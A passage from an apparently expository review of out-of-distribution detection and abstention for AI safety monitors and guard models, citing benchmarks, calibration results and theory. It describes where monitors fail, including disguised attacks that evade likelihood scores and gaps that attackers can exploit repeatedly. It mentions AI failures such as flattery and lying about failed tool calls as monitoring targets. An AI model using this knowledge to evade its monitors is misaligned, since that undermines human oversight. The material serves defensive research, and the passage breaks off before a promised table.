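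For abstention, it matters more whether a score predicts bad outputs. Crowd workers rated 400 summaries, and Ren and colleagues measured how well each score agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for none. Perplexity reached 0.256 on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues. The relative distance was nearly useless on BBC articles alone (0.053), but reached 0.385 when the researchers pooled all four sources, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. The sum of an input's percentile ranks on the two scores reached 0.415. Perplexity helped find bad summaries of familiar articles, and the distance helped find articles too unfamiliar for the model to summarise well.

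### Fine-tuned model against base model

A background model for text should give ordinary language a high probability whatever its subject. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, use a pre-trained language model for this purpose. They fine-tune a copy on familiar text and score an input by

score = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

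A high score marks the input as unfamiliar. Suppose the base model gives a legal document a log-likelihood of −500 and a copy fine-tuned on law gives it −420. A short recipe might get −100 from the base model and −110 from the copy. Both models give the recipe a higher likelihood, but its score is 10 and the legal document's is −80, so the ratio correctly marks the recipe as less familiar. A developer who has fine-tuned a model usually has both models already.

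These are AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters:

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Captions of photographs | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to an assistant | Requests it does not cover | 0.821 | 0.917 |

The top two rows are even more extreme than the results on house numbers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than captions or single sentences. The difference in length also makes these pairs easy to tell apart. An AUROC of 0.002 means that a filter rejecting high likelihoods would have been almost perfect, and several older methods had already passed 0.95. The bottom row is a harder test because the requests are similar in style. The ratio helped there,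 but a method that uses the labels of the familiar requests did better, reaching 0.982.

The ratio did not always win. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on four collections of spam, after fine-tuning only on legitimate messages:

| Collection | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages (SMS) | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Mailing list on linguistics | 0.552 | 0.967 |

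At a threshold that caught 95% of the spam in SpamAssassin, likelihood wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate emails and the ratio flagged 30%, so the difference between them is larger than it looks. Spammers often misspell words in text messages on purpose to avoid filters, and the SpamAssassin emails contain technical headers. Neither looks like normal language, so the base model also assigns them low probability, and the ratio cancels the signal that raw likelihood uses. This is a problem for safety monitors, because people who attack language models also disguise words.

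When the researchers had examples of spam, they could fine-tune the background model on them. The likelihood ratio between this spam model and a model of legitimate messages scored 1.000 on text messages. But training on spam makes the method a classifier for two known classes rather than a detector of unfamiliar text.

A ratio can also do worse than chance, which is an AUROC of 0.5. For MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214 at telling general-knowledge questions from mathematical ones. Zhang and colleagues think short questions contain too little information, so they had MetaMath answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.739. But for a model fine-tuned on law, this version scored 0.392 on the same general-knowledge questions and 0.005 on questions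 about everyday physical tasks. A ratio computed on the answer alone scored 0.908 and 0.992 on those questions. It was the only version that stayed above 0.5 in every test, although it reached only 0.638 for MetaMath. An operator would need examples of unfamiliar questions to find out which version works.

### Formal prose and the missing denominator

Detectors of AI-written text use likelihood the other way round, treating predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it. This makes them more likely to flag careful human writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) compared formal and informal human-written texts. A fair score would rank the formal text as more machine-like in about half of the pairs. A score based on average log-probability did so in 67.5%, and a related score based on the rank of each word did so in 90.7%.

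By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio

p(x | AI) / p(x | human)

A perplexity detector uses only a rough version of the likelihood ratio's numerator. Suppose a formal human essay has a log-likelihood of −200 under a model of AI text and −190 under a model of human text, while an AI essay of the same length has −210 and −230. The numerator alone ranks the human essay as more AI-like than the AI essay. The log ratio ranks them correctly, at −10 for the human essay and +20 for the AI essay.

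As Smirnov restored the denominator in small steps, the preference for flagging formal text fell from 78% of pairs to 51%. In a second test, the denominator came from a small language model fine-tuned on human writing. This raised the AUROC from 0.838 to 0.992 against newspaper journalism and from 0.805 to 0.907 against student essays, although these figures use the best weight for the denominator. However, scores with the denominator were worse at recognising text from new AI models.

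A safety monitor that abstained on high perplexity would probably send slang, dialect and misspelled requests to review more often than polished ones, whether or not they were harmful.

### LLaDA-Guard

A guard model usually reads a text and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, reverse this with LLaDA-Guard, which asks which label better explains the text. Researchers call this class-conditional scoring. The score is a log-likelihood ratio:

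s = log p(text | context, unsafe) − log p(text | context, safe)

p(unsafe) = sigmoid(s)

The guard's only context is the label when it judges a prompt, and the label and the prompt when it judges a response. Treating a positive score as "unsafe" assumes that both labels are equally common. If only 1% of traffic is harmful, an operator can subtract log(99), or 4.6, from the score to correct for this.

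LLaDA-Guard builds on LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. Such a model does not give an exact likelihood, so the guard estimates one for each label:

1. Put the label in view and hide a random 15% of the tokens in the text under judgement.
2. Add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens.
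3. Multiply by the number of tokens in the text and divide by the number hidden.
4. Repeat with new random choices, three times in all, and average.

For a prompt of 40 tokens, the guard hides six at a time. If their log-probabilities add up to −9.0 under "unsafe" and −9.6 under "safe", the estimates are −60 and −64. The score is 4, so the probability of "unsafe" is 98%.

The training loss has two parts:

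loss = −log p(correct label) + λ × (−log p(text | context, correct label))

The first part is the usual classification loss, with sigmoid(s) as the probability of "unsafe". It depends only on the difference between the two likelihoods, so, as Lek and colleagues point out, both could be very low as long as the one for the correct label is higher. The second part rewards the model for giving the text a high likelihood under its correct label, and λ sets the weight of this part.

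In theory, a guard that has to model the likelihood of every word will rely less on a few alarming ones. Lek and colleagues tested this by attaching the same safe response first to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the share of responses labelled unsafe by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard, a guard from Alibaba. Two guards with separate instructions for prompts and responses did better still, with increases below 1 point.

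LLaDA-Guard was fine-tuned on 40,000 examples and compared with twelve other guards on seven benchmarks held out of its training. Six contain both safe and unsafe items, and the seventh contains only harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a mosquito. In the table, AUPRC measures how well a guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is averaged over all seven benchmarks.

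| Guard | F1 (six benchmarks) | AUPRC (six benchmarks) | Accuracy on harmless prompts | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.9% | 92.7% | 87.9% | 0.0875 |
| WildGuard 7B | 84.8% | 92.7% | 77.0% | 0.1091 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8% | 94.1% | 80.2% | 0.1384 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.1% | 87.3% | 94.8% | 0.0951 |

LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard in F1 is too small to mean much, and each had the higher F1 on three of the six benchmarks. LLaDA-Guard's advantage over Qwen3Guard in calibration is clearer, though Llama Guard 3 is nearly as well calibrated. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven benchmarks, but it has the best average because its ECE never exceeded 0.16, while Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 each reached 0.27 on one benchmark.

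Lek and colleagues also measured the overconfident-error rate, the share of all items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is closer to what an operator needs, because a 90% confidence threshold would accept all these errors. Their chart gives no exact figures, but it shows that LLaDA-Guard has a low ECE and few overconfident errors, and that Qwen3Guard is substantially higher on both. The Brier scores limit how high the rates can be. Each overconfident error adds at least 0.9² = 0.81 to the sum of squared gaps, so LLaDA-Guard's average Brier score of 0.0845 allows at most 10.4% overconfident errors, and Qwen3Guard's 0.1129 allows at most 13.9%.

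To check whether the scoring method makes the difference, the researchers also had the same network predict the verdict directly. Its F1 averaged 4.1 points lower across five benchmarks than with class-conditional scoring. But this comparison favours class-conditional scoring, because the network was trained to model texts given a label, not to predict the verdict.

### Relative fit and absolute fit

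These results concern verdicts on fairly standard benchmarks. Abstaining on unfamiliar text is a different problem, because the score measures only relative fit (how much better one label explains the text than the other), not absolute fit (how well either label explains it).

Suppose a text of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of −900 under "safe" and −880 under "unsafe". The score is 20, so the guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.999999998. But the text fits both labels very badly. Even under "unsafe", the average log-probability per token is −8.8, a perplexity of about 6,600. An ordinary harmful request of the same length might have log-likelihoods of −320 under "safe" and −300 under "unsafe", with a perplexity of 20 under "unsafe". It would get the same score and confidence.

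As with the softmax, only the difference between the log-likelihoods matters. They add up over tokens, so a small difference per token can become near-certainty in a long text. Here each token is on average about 1.2 times as probable under "unsafe" as under "safe", which becomes a factor of about 500 million over 100 tokens. On strange text, the difference may be an accident of how the network extrapolates.

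The second part of the training loss distinguishes the two texts, at 880λ for the strange one and 300λ for the ordinary one, while the first part is practically zero for both. But the second part applies only to texts in the training data, so it pushes the model to fit those texts well and does not determine what happens to unfamiliar ones.

To detect the strange text, the guard would have to use the likelihoods themselves. With equally common labels, the likelihood of a text under the whole model is the average of the two:

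p(text) = ½ p(text | safe) + ½ p(text | unsafe)

A threshold on log p(text) would easily separate the strange text (−880.7) from the ordinary request (−300.7). But this threshold is Bishop's filter again, with all its faults. For example, a new kind of harm described in everyday English might have log-likelihoods of −250 under "safe" and −270 under "unsafe". Its perplexity would be 12, so the filter would accept it as more typical than the ordinary request, and the guard would then confidently label it safe.

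LLaDA-Guard's likelihoods could also be too high for strange text that is repetitive. The model fills in hidden words with 85% of the text visible, which makes many of them easy to guess. If a text repeats one strange phrase many times, the model could predict the hidden copies from the visible ones. An estimate that covered all proportions of hidden text would give such a text a lower likelihood, but would need more computation.

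### What researchers have measured

Lek and colleagues warn that better calibration on their benchmarks does not guarantee robustness to new kinds of input. They do not test LLaDA-Guard's absolute likelihoods on unfamiliar text, and nobody appears to have published such a test for any other guard that compares labels in this way.

There is evidence from a similar classifier with a simpler task. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, trained a small language model to predict the words of a request given its type, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. They then averaged the likelihood over all the types, weighted by how common each type is, as in the formula above. Their background model learned from the same requests after random words had replaced half the original ones. They tested the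 scores on requests that annotators wrote to fall outside the system's abilities, and on another dataset from which they had removed some types of request during training. The AUROCs were:

| Score | Requests written to be out of scope | Types removed from training |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier | 0.708 | 0.935 |
| Likelihood, ignoring types | 0.954 | 0.817 |
| Likelihood, averaged over types | 0.974 | 0.852 |
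| The same, divided by the background model | 0.979 | 0.958 |

Absolute likelihood was not reversed here. Requests in both datasets average about seven words, so differences in length probably mattered less than in the tests on newsgroup posts. But on the removed types, absolute likelihood did worse than the softmax confidence it was meant to improve on, and only the background model fixed this.

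A class-conditional guard could use the same repair by adding "neither" as a third explanation and taking its likelihood from the original language model, before any safety training. If that model gave the strange text a log-likelihood of −860, "neither" would fit better than either label, and the guard should abstain. If it gave the ordinary harmful request −330, the guard should keep its verdict. The spam results suggest that this would fail on a disguised attack to which the original model also assigns a low likelihood, such as −890. The guard would still label the attack "unsafe" or "safe" with full confidence, and catching it would require a second threshold on absolute likelihood.

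In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured how much absolute fit adds to guards that predict a verdict directly. They trained their own guards on data without seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls, then tested them on those failures. With a low false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations, a guard alone caught 39% of the failures on average. Adding perplexity and a Mahalanobis distance raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard with 20 times as many parameters.

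## Can any method catch every unfamiliar input, and would that be enough?

No detector works on every kind of unfamiliar input, whether it uses confidence, distance or likelihood. Even a perfect detector would miss many of a monitor's mistakes, because a monitor can also be wrong about familiar inputs. It would also flag unfamiliar inputs that the monitor can judge correctly.

### Every score has blind spots

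Most detectors give each input a single score and compare it with a threshold. Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error for the high likelihoods of house numbers, but they also prove that any such score does no better than guessing on some unfamiliar distributions. This is true even if the score uses the exact distribution of familiar data, and so has no estimation error. The proof assumes only that different inputs can have the same score.

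To construct such a distribution, start with the familiar one and move probability between inputs that share a score. The mix of inputs changes, but each score occurs as often as before, so every threshold rejects the same share of both distributions. In this example, the score is a request's exact probability in familiar traffic:

| Request | Score | Familiar traffic | Changed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
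| Recipe | 0.4 | 40% | 80% |
| Weather | 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| Poem | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| Riddle | 0.1 | 10% | 20% |

A threshold that rejects scores of 0.1 rejects 20% of each kind of traffic, and the AUROC is 0.5. The typicality test fails too, because it uses only the likelihood.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example with two features that follow a standard Gaussian. They move every point onto the diagonal, where both features are equal, without changing its distance from the centre. The density depends only on that distance, so a likelihood filter can't detect the change. A rule that rejects points whose two features are almost equal would catch all the moved points and reject few familiar ones. But it would miss a shift that raises both features by the same amount.

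Combining detectors doesn't remove the problem, because the combined score is still a single number. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability. The sum helped some image classifiers detect photographs of textures, but had no clear advantage on two other sets of unfamiliar images.

But the proposition is less damaging than it sounds, because the changed traffic in the table contains only requests that also occur in familiar traffic, and an operator may be happy to accept another recipe. A harder question is whether detection is possible when unfamiliar inputs never occur in familiar data.

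### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study detection algorithms trained only on familiar examples. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best available rule as the number of training examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions the designer considers possible.

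If every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible, detection is not learnable, because some pairs overlap. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of familiar prompts and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and look the same in both groups. If 10% of all traffic is unfamiliar, accepting medical questions causes errors on 5% of traffic and rejecting them causes errors on 9%, so the detector should accept them. If 50% is unfamiliar, accepting them causes errors on 25% and rejecting them on 5%, so it should reject them. The training data are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

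Fang and colleagues prove that even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection can be unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity, which include ordinary neural networks. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this to detectors of any complexity, even if the algorithm can draw any finite number of examples before it stops. However many it draws, an input not among them could be a rare familiar one or an unfamiliar one.

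Garov and Chaudhuri also find assumptions that make detection learnable:

| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features |
| The same, and familiar inputs have a density | Yes |

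For the second row, if the distance separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is τ, the detector accepts every input within τ of a training example. No unfamiliar input can be that close, and the accepted region gradually fills the familiar one as training examples are added. This is a nearest-neighbour detector, and Fang and colleagues also prove that its score works in this case if the input space is bounded.

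Even a learnable problem may not be practical to solve. If each feature ranges over ten times the distance τ, a grid of examples at that spacing needs 10 points for one feature, 100 for two and 10 billion for ten. Real data fill only a small part of such a space, which reduces the number needed. Assuming a gap is also hard to justify for text, where a harmful prompt may differ from a harmless one by a single word. Fang and colleagues leave the theory of such close cases open.

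They also prove that, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, large enough networks with softmax or energy scores can learn to tell them apart if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Prompts of limited length meet this condition, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 ten-token prompts, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

### Choosing which unfamiliar inputs matter

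Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. A designer therefore has to decide which unfamiliar inputs matter, and the best detector depends on that choice. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that scores inputs by their exact density under the familiar distribution has an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as more unusual gives 0.92, the best possible. But if the unfamiliar data are centred on −2 instead, that rule's AUROC falls to 0.08, while the density filter's stays at 0.86.

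The same trade-off appears in real features. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet and computed the Mahalanobis score from only the combinations of features that best separated familiar images from a given unfamiliar set. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for one set of new objects made detection worse for textures and for a collection of plants and animals.

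An extra class for "anything else" has the same limitation. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines.

Testing a safety monitor on unfamiliar inputs requires a list of specific categories, such as "documents longer than any in the training data" or "requests in languages with fewer than a thousand training examples." "New kinds of harm" is too vague to build a test from. An attacker will look for inputs outside the listed categories, so the operator has to keep extending the list.

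### Unfamiliar or wrong

Even with a good list, a detector of unfamiliar inputs may not do what the operator wants. These are examples of the four possible cases in moderation:

| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A request for a soup recipe, labelled safe | A sarcastic insult without a slur, labelled safe |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A threat in new slang, labelled unsafe | A new kind of investment fraud, labelled safe |

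An operator who wants to avoid errors needs to reject the inputs the guard gets wrong (the right-hand column), but a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects all the unfamiliar ones (the bottom row). Suppose a guard gives 45 wrong verdicts on 900 familiar prompts and 40 on 100 unfamiliar ones. The detector sends all 100 unfamiliar prompts to review, including 60 that the guard got right. This catches 40 of the 85 errors, and the guard is still wrong on 5% of the prompts it handles itself.

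Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that designers should judge a monitor by the model errors it catches. They call catching these errors out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right. Their monitors check image classifiers, which is a different job from flagging unsafe text. One advantage of their approach is that errors are easier to define than unfamiliarity. When they brightened photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55% and 38%. It isn't obvious at which step the photographs become unfamiliar, but anyone with the labels can count the errors.

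Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using the true label of each image as familiar or unfamiliar. They tested it with three familiar datasets, two classifiers and 27 unfamiliar datasets, which contained new classes, altered images or deliberate attacks. With new classes, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong, the detector still missed more than 7% of the classifiers' errors in most cases. With altered images and attacks, it missed more of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

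The 7% depends heavily on what share of the test images are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of familiar inputs and every unfamiliar input wrong. If half the inputs are unfamiliar, the perfect detector misses about 5% of the errors. If 1% are unfamiliar, which may be closer to ordinary traffic, it misses 83%.

Testing detectors on how well they spot unfamiliar inputs can also lead a designer to choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six existing detectors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of each class's training examples and rejects anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. They then left out the training images that the classifier got wrong, which had made the boxes too large. This raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

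### Failure detection across many shifts

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, make a similar argument with a larger comparison. They took confidence scores from four research fields that rarely compare their methods and tested them on six image datasets, with changes ranging from blur to entirely new classes. Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. These are some of the results for one type of classifier:

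| Test images | Softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs of a hundred kinds of object | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Known categories, with kinds left out of training | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Tissue slides from a different hospital | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| Photographs from new categories | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| House numbers mixed with photographs of objects | 0.053 | 0.049 |

The distance score did better only when the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, as in the bottom two rows, where every answer on an unfamiliar image is wrong. For these tests, Jaeger and colleagues also removed the familiar images that the classifier got wrong, which favours methods that detect unfamiliarity. When the new images still belonged to known classes, the distance score rejected too many correct answers. No method from the literature beat the simple softmax score across the whole range.

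Rounding also made the softmax score perform worse than it could. Computers usually store probabilities with 32 bits, which rounds very high confidences to exactly 1 and loses their order. With 64 bits, the AUROC for separating one classifier's errors from its correct answers rose from 0.86 to 0.95. A guard with two labels has the same problem, since logit gaps of 20 and 40 both round to a confidence of 1, but ranking inputs by the gap itself avoids it.

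Li and colleagues think the mismatch extends to epistemic uncertainty, which many researchers consider the right basis for detection. Enough training pictures of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks would remove the uncertainty about a classifier's parameters, but the classifier could still be given a picture of another animal. In their experiment, adding training data made this uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

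They also found that detecting unfamiliar inputs conflicts with handling them well. Training with outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered images of known classes. Similar training might lead a guard to send new slang for review when it would otherwise have judged it correctly.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) argues for detection on the grounds that, without further assumptions, a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs can be arbitrarily bad. It concludes that a reliable system should first check whether it can process an input at all. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, goes further and states that a model cannot make correct predictions outside its training set. That claim is too strong, since the classifier tested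 on brightened photographs got 80% of them right.

A better argument is that a right answer on an unfamiliar input may be luck. Suppose a guard has learned nothing about Finnish and labels every Finnish prompt safe. If 1% of these prompts are harmful, the guard is right 99% of the time. With the earlier losses of 20 for a miss and 0.5 for a review, passing every prompt has an expected loss of 0.2 per prompt, the lowest of any policy. But the guard's accuracy depends entirely on who sends the prompts. If attackers discover the gap and the harmful share rises to 20%, the expected loss rises to 4, and the guard's confidence won't reflect the change.

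*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves that a classifier that relies on background features will confidently label some unfamiliar inputs that contain nothing relevant to any label. A score trained on familiar data to predict errors would probably accept these labels, because the background usually matches the label in that data.

Errors on unfamiliar inputs may also occur together. If each of 1,000 verdicts has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there will be about ten errors, and more than 20 are very unlikely. If all the verdicts depend on the same gap in training, there may instead be a 1% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average is ten errors in both cases, and AURC does not distinguish between them because it counts errors without regard to their cause or consequences. For a safety monitor, the second case is much worse because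 an attacker who finds one such gap can use it repeatedly.

Safety engineers also have reason to detect unfamiliar inputs because a safety claim applies only within a defined range of operating conditions, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) explains. Outside that range, the evidence for the claim no longer covers the system, even if its next answer is right.

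These arguments support the goal more than they support the existing tools. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images. In skin photographs, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks, which resemble the lesions the classifier looks for, than for black ones. Most methods got worse when the unfamiliar object looked less like what the classifier had learned to examine. A detector built on a monitor's features might miss a new attack because it looks nothing like known harms.

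### When to reject unfamiliar inputs

Critics of detection are right when an operator can label examples of the expected changes and the errors do similar, limited harm. The operator can then measure which score leaves the fewest errors, and has no reason to reject new slang that the guard handles well. This measurement also includes errors on familiar inputs, which no detector of unfamiliarity will catch.

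Defenders are right when every available answer must be wrong, as when an animal classifier is shown a bicycle. They are also right when nobody has labels for the new inputs and a mistake could be very harmful or easy to repeat, because the lack of evidence is then a reason to abstain. Many monitors face both situations, which is why the combined rejection rules described earlier include both risks.

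An operator can sometimes find out whether a particular group of unfamiliar inputs needs review by labelling a sample. At the costs used above, reviewing prompts that the guard would pass is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of them are harmful. If the operator checks 119 randomly chosen Finnish prompts that the guard labelled safe and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident that less than 2.5% of all such prompts are harmful. The operator could then stop sending these prompts to review, but would have to keep checking new samples in case attackers start writing in Finnish.

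## How well do safety monitors abstain in practice?

Most direct tests of abstention in safety monitors date from 2026. They show that a monitor has low confidence in many of the errors it makes on ordinary moderation data. But a confidence threshold chosen for one kind of input often sends far more or far fewer cases to review when it is applied to another.

### Reviewing the least confident verdicts

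Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark combines seven existing test sets into one task, in which a model either flags an item or leaves it alone. Each set contributes about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. They include offensive dialogue, immoral actions and harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. Hu ranked the verdicts of six general-purpose language models by confidence and measured the error rate on the items that reviewers would not see:

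| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed | Errors caught by reviewing 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 64% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Reviewing a random half of the items would catch about 50% of the errors, so choosing items by confidence helped every model. It helped OLMo and Llama least, and they made the most errors. Confidence still helped when Hu ranked items separately within each test set, so the gains did not come simply from sending the hardest sets to review. With this ranking, the error rate at 50% coverage was 7.4% for Gemma and 19.3% for OLMo.

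Reviewers would see a different mix of errors in ordinary traffic. OLMo missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones, so about five in six of its errors in this test were misses. At the same rates, about 95% of its errors would be false alarms if only 1% of items were harmful.

Hu also asked the models to state their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probability of the chosen label but worse at separating errors from correct answers. For OLMo, using stated confidence cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.127 to 0.040 but raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from 0.246 to 0.305. An operator who chose between the two signals by calibration would therefore pick the wrong one for abstention.

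These tests measure confidence on mixed moderation data more than on new kinds of input. The benchmarks are public, and two of the four guard models that Hu tested had trained on data that overlapped with them. ShieldGemma comes closest to a test of new content because its policy covers only four types of harm. It missed half of the harmful items and had the highest AURC of the four guards, 0.174, compared with 0.069 for WildGuard, though its false-alarm rate was the lowest, at 3.8%. ShieldGemma's confidence is about whether an item violates its own policy, so it may confidently, and even correctly, answer "no violation" for a harm that the policy leaves out, which lowering the confidence threshold would not fix.

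### A second model that checks the guard

A guard's own confidence isn't always available. Commercial guards may return only a verdict, and privacy rules may prevent staff from reading users' messages to check it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, train a second model to predict whether a guard's verdict is right, given only the text and the verdict. They used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attacks on AI systems and harmless prompts. In each round they left out one whole dataset, developed the second model on the other twelve, and tested it on the one left out. This is a harder test than Safety-Flag, and the guards themselves did badly on it:

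| Guard | Accuracy | Harmful inputs missed | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 as checker | Accuracy of Phi-4 as checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 82–84% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 76–79% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 81–83% | 76% |

GPT-5.4 was prompted with an instruction and ten labelled examples, while Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was fine-tuned for the task. Because there are only two labels, a checker that marks a verdict as wrong in effect gives the opposite verdict. A checker that is right 84% of the time would therefore be an 84% accurate guard, and much of the improvement probably comes from using a more capable model.

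GPT-5.4 returned only yes or no, so the researchers tested abstention with the smaller checkers, which return a probability. Without ranking, the three guards had AURCs of 0.33 to 0.44. The best checker for each guard reduced this to 0.17 to 0.22. If the operator accepted an error rate of 15%, the system could keep 37.5% to 52.0% of the guards' decisions, or 23.8% to 36.1% at an error rate of 10%. In nearly every case, at least half of the decisions would have to be handled another way, and the rest would still contain more errors than most operators would want.

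Those shares also depend on the operator knowing where to set the threshold. Faulkner and colleagues calculated them from the test data's labels. An operator with a new dataset has no such labels and can't rely on the checker's probabilities either, since the lowest average ECE was 20.6%. The experiment also doesn't show whether a checker ranks errors better than the guard's own confidence would, because the baseline was an unranked list of decisions.

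Phi-4's ranking of verdicts did carry over to new data, separating right from wrong within the held-out datasets with an average AUROC of 0.73 to 0.78. But results varied a lot between datasets. GPT-5.4 with fixed examples was more accurate than Granite Guardian on 11 of the 13 datasets, but more accurate than Qwen3Guard on only 6. A fine-tuned Llama model lowered accuracy for two of the three guards. To protect privacy further, the researchers gave the checker only a noisy binary fingerprint of each text. It could then keep less than 2% of two guards' decisions at an error rate of 10%.

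### Learned escalation

A checker can do more if it also sees how the first model reached its answer. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) build such a checker for companies that use a general-purpose language model to moderate text and video. The model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A simple regression estimates the chance that its answer is right, using the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence and whether it chose an inconclusive option. Cases with a low estimate go to a person.

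Having two inconclusive answers is useful because a blurred video frame needs a senior reviewer, while a case that the rules don't cover needs a new rule. Across Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models, the combined score gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any single measure of uncertainty. Having the model reason before answering inflated its confidence and harmed calibration.

The cost savings are less certain than the improvement in ranking, because the cost formula used by Bachar and colleagues overstates the value of review. They estimate that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. If an error costs 1, a review that prevents one saves 0.36. But the formula charges 1 for trusting a wrong answer and −0.36 for reviewing one, which makes the saving 1.36.

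Under Chow's rule, reviewing a plain "yes" or "no" is never worthwhile at that price, because a review costs more than half as much as an error. Review makes more sense for the inconclusive answers, which can't simply be reversed, and for harms where an error costs far more than a reviewer's time.

### A threshold on unfamiliar formats

Even a good ranking needs a threshold, and thresholds may not transfer to new formats. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) test this in *UNIGUARD* on a small guard with 0.6 billion parameters. They rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets in several formats, such as a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. One part of the training loss pulls the guard's confidence on each version towards the average probability it assigns to the correct label on the other versions. This part penalises overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

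The researchers then chose a confidence threshold that accepted at least 80% of verdicts on development data, and applied it to three benchmarks with unfamiliar log formats or rules. They did the same for a version of the guard trained without the calibration loss:

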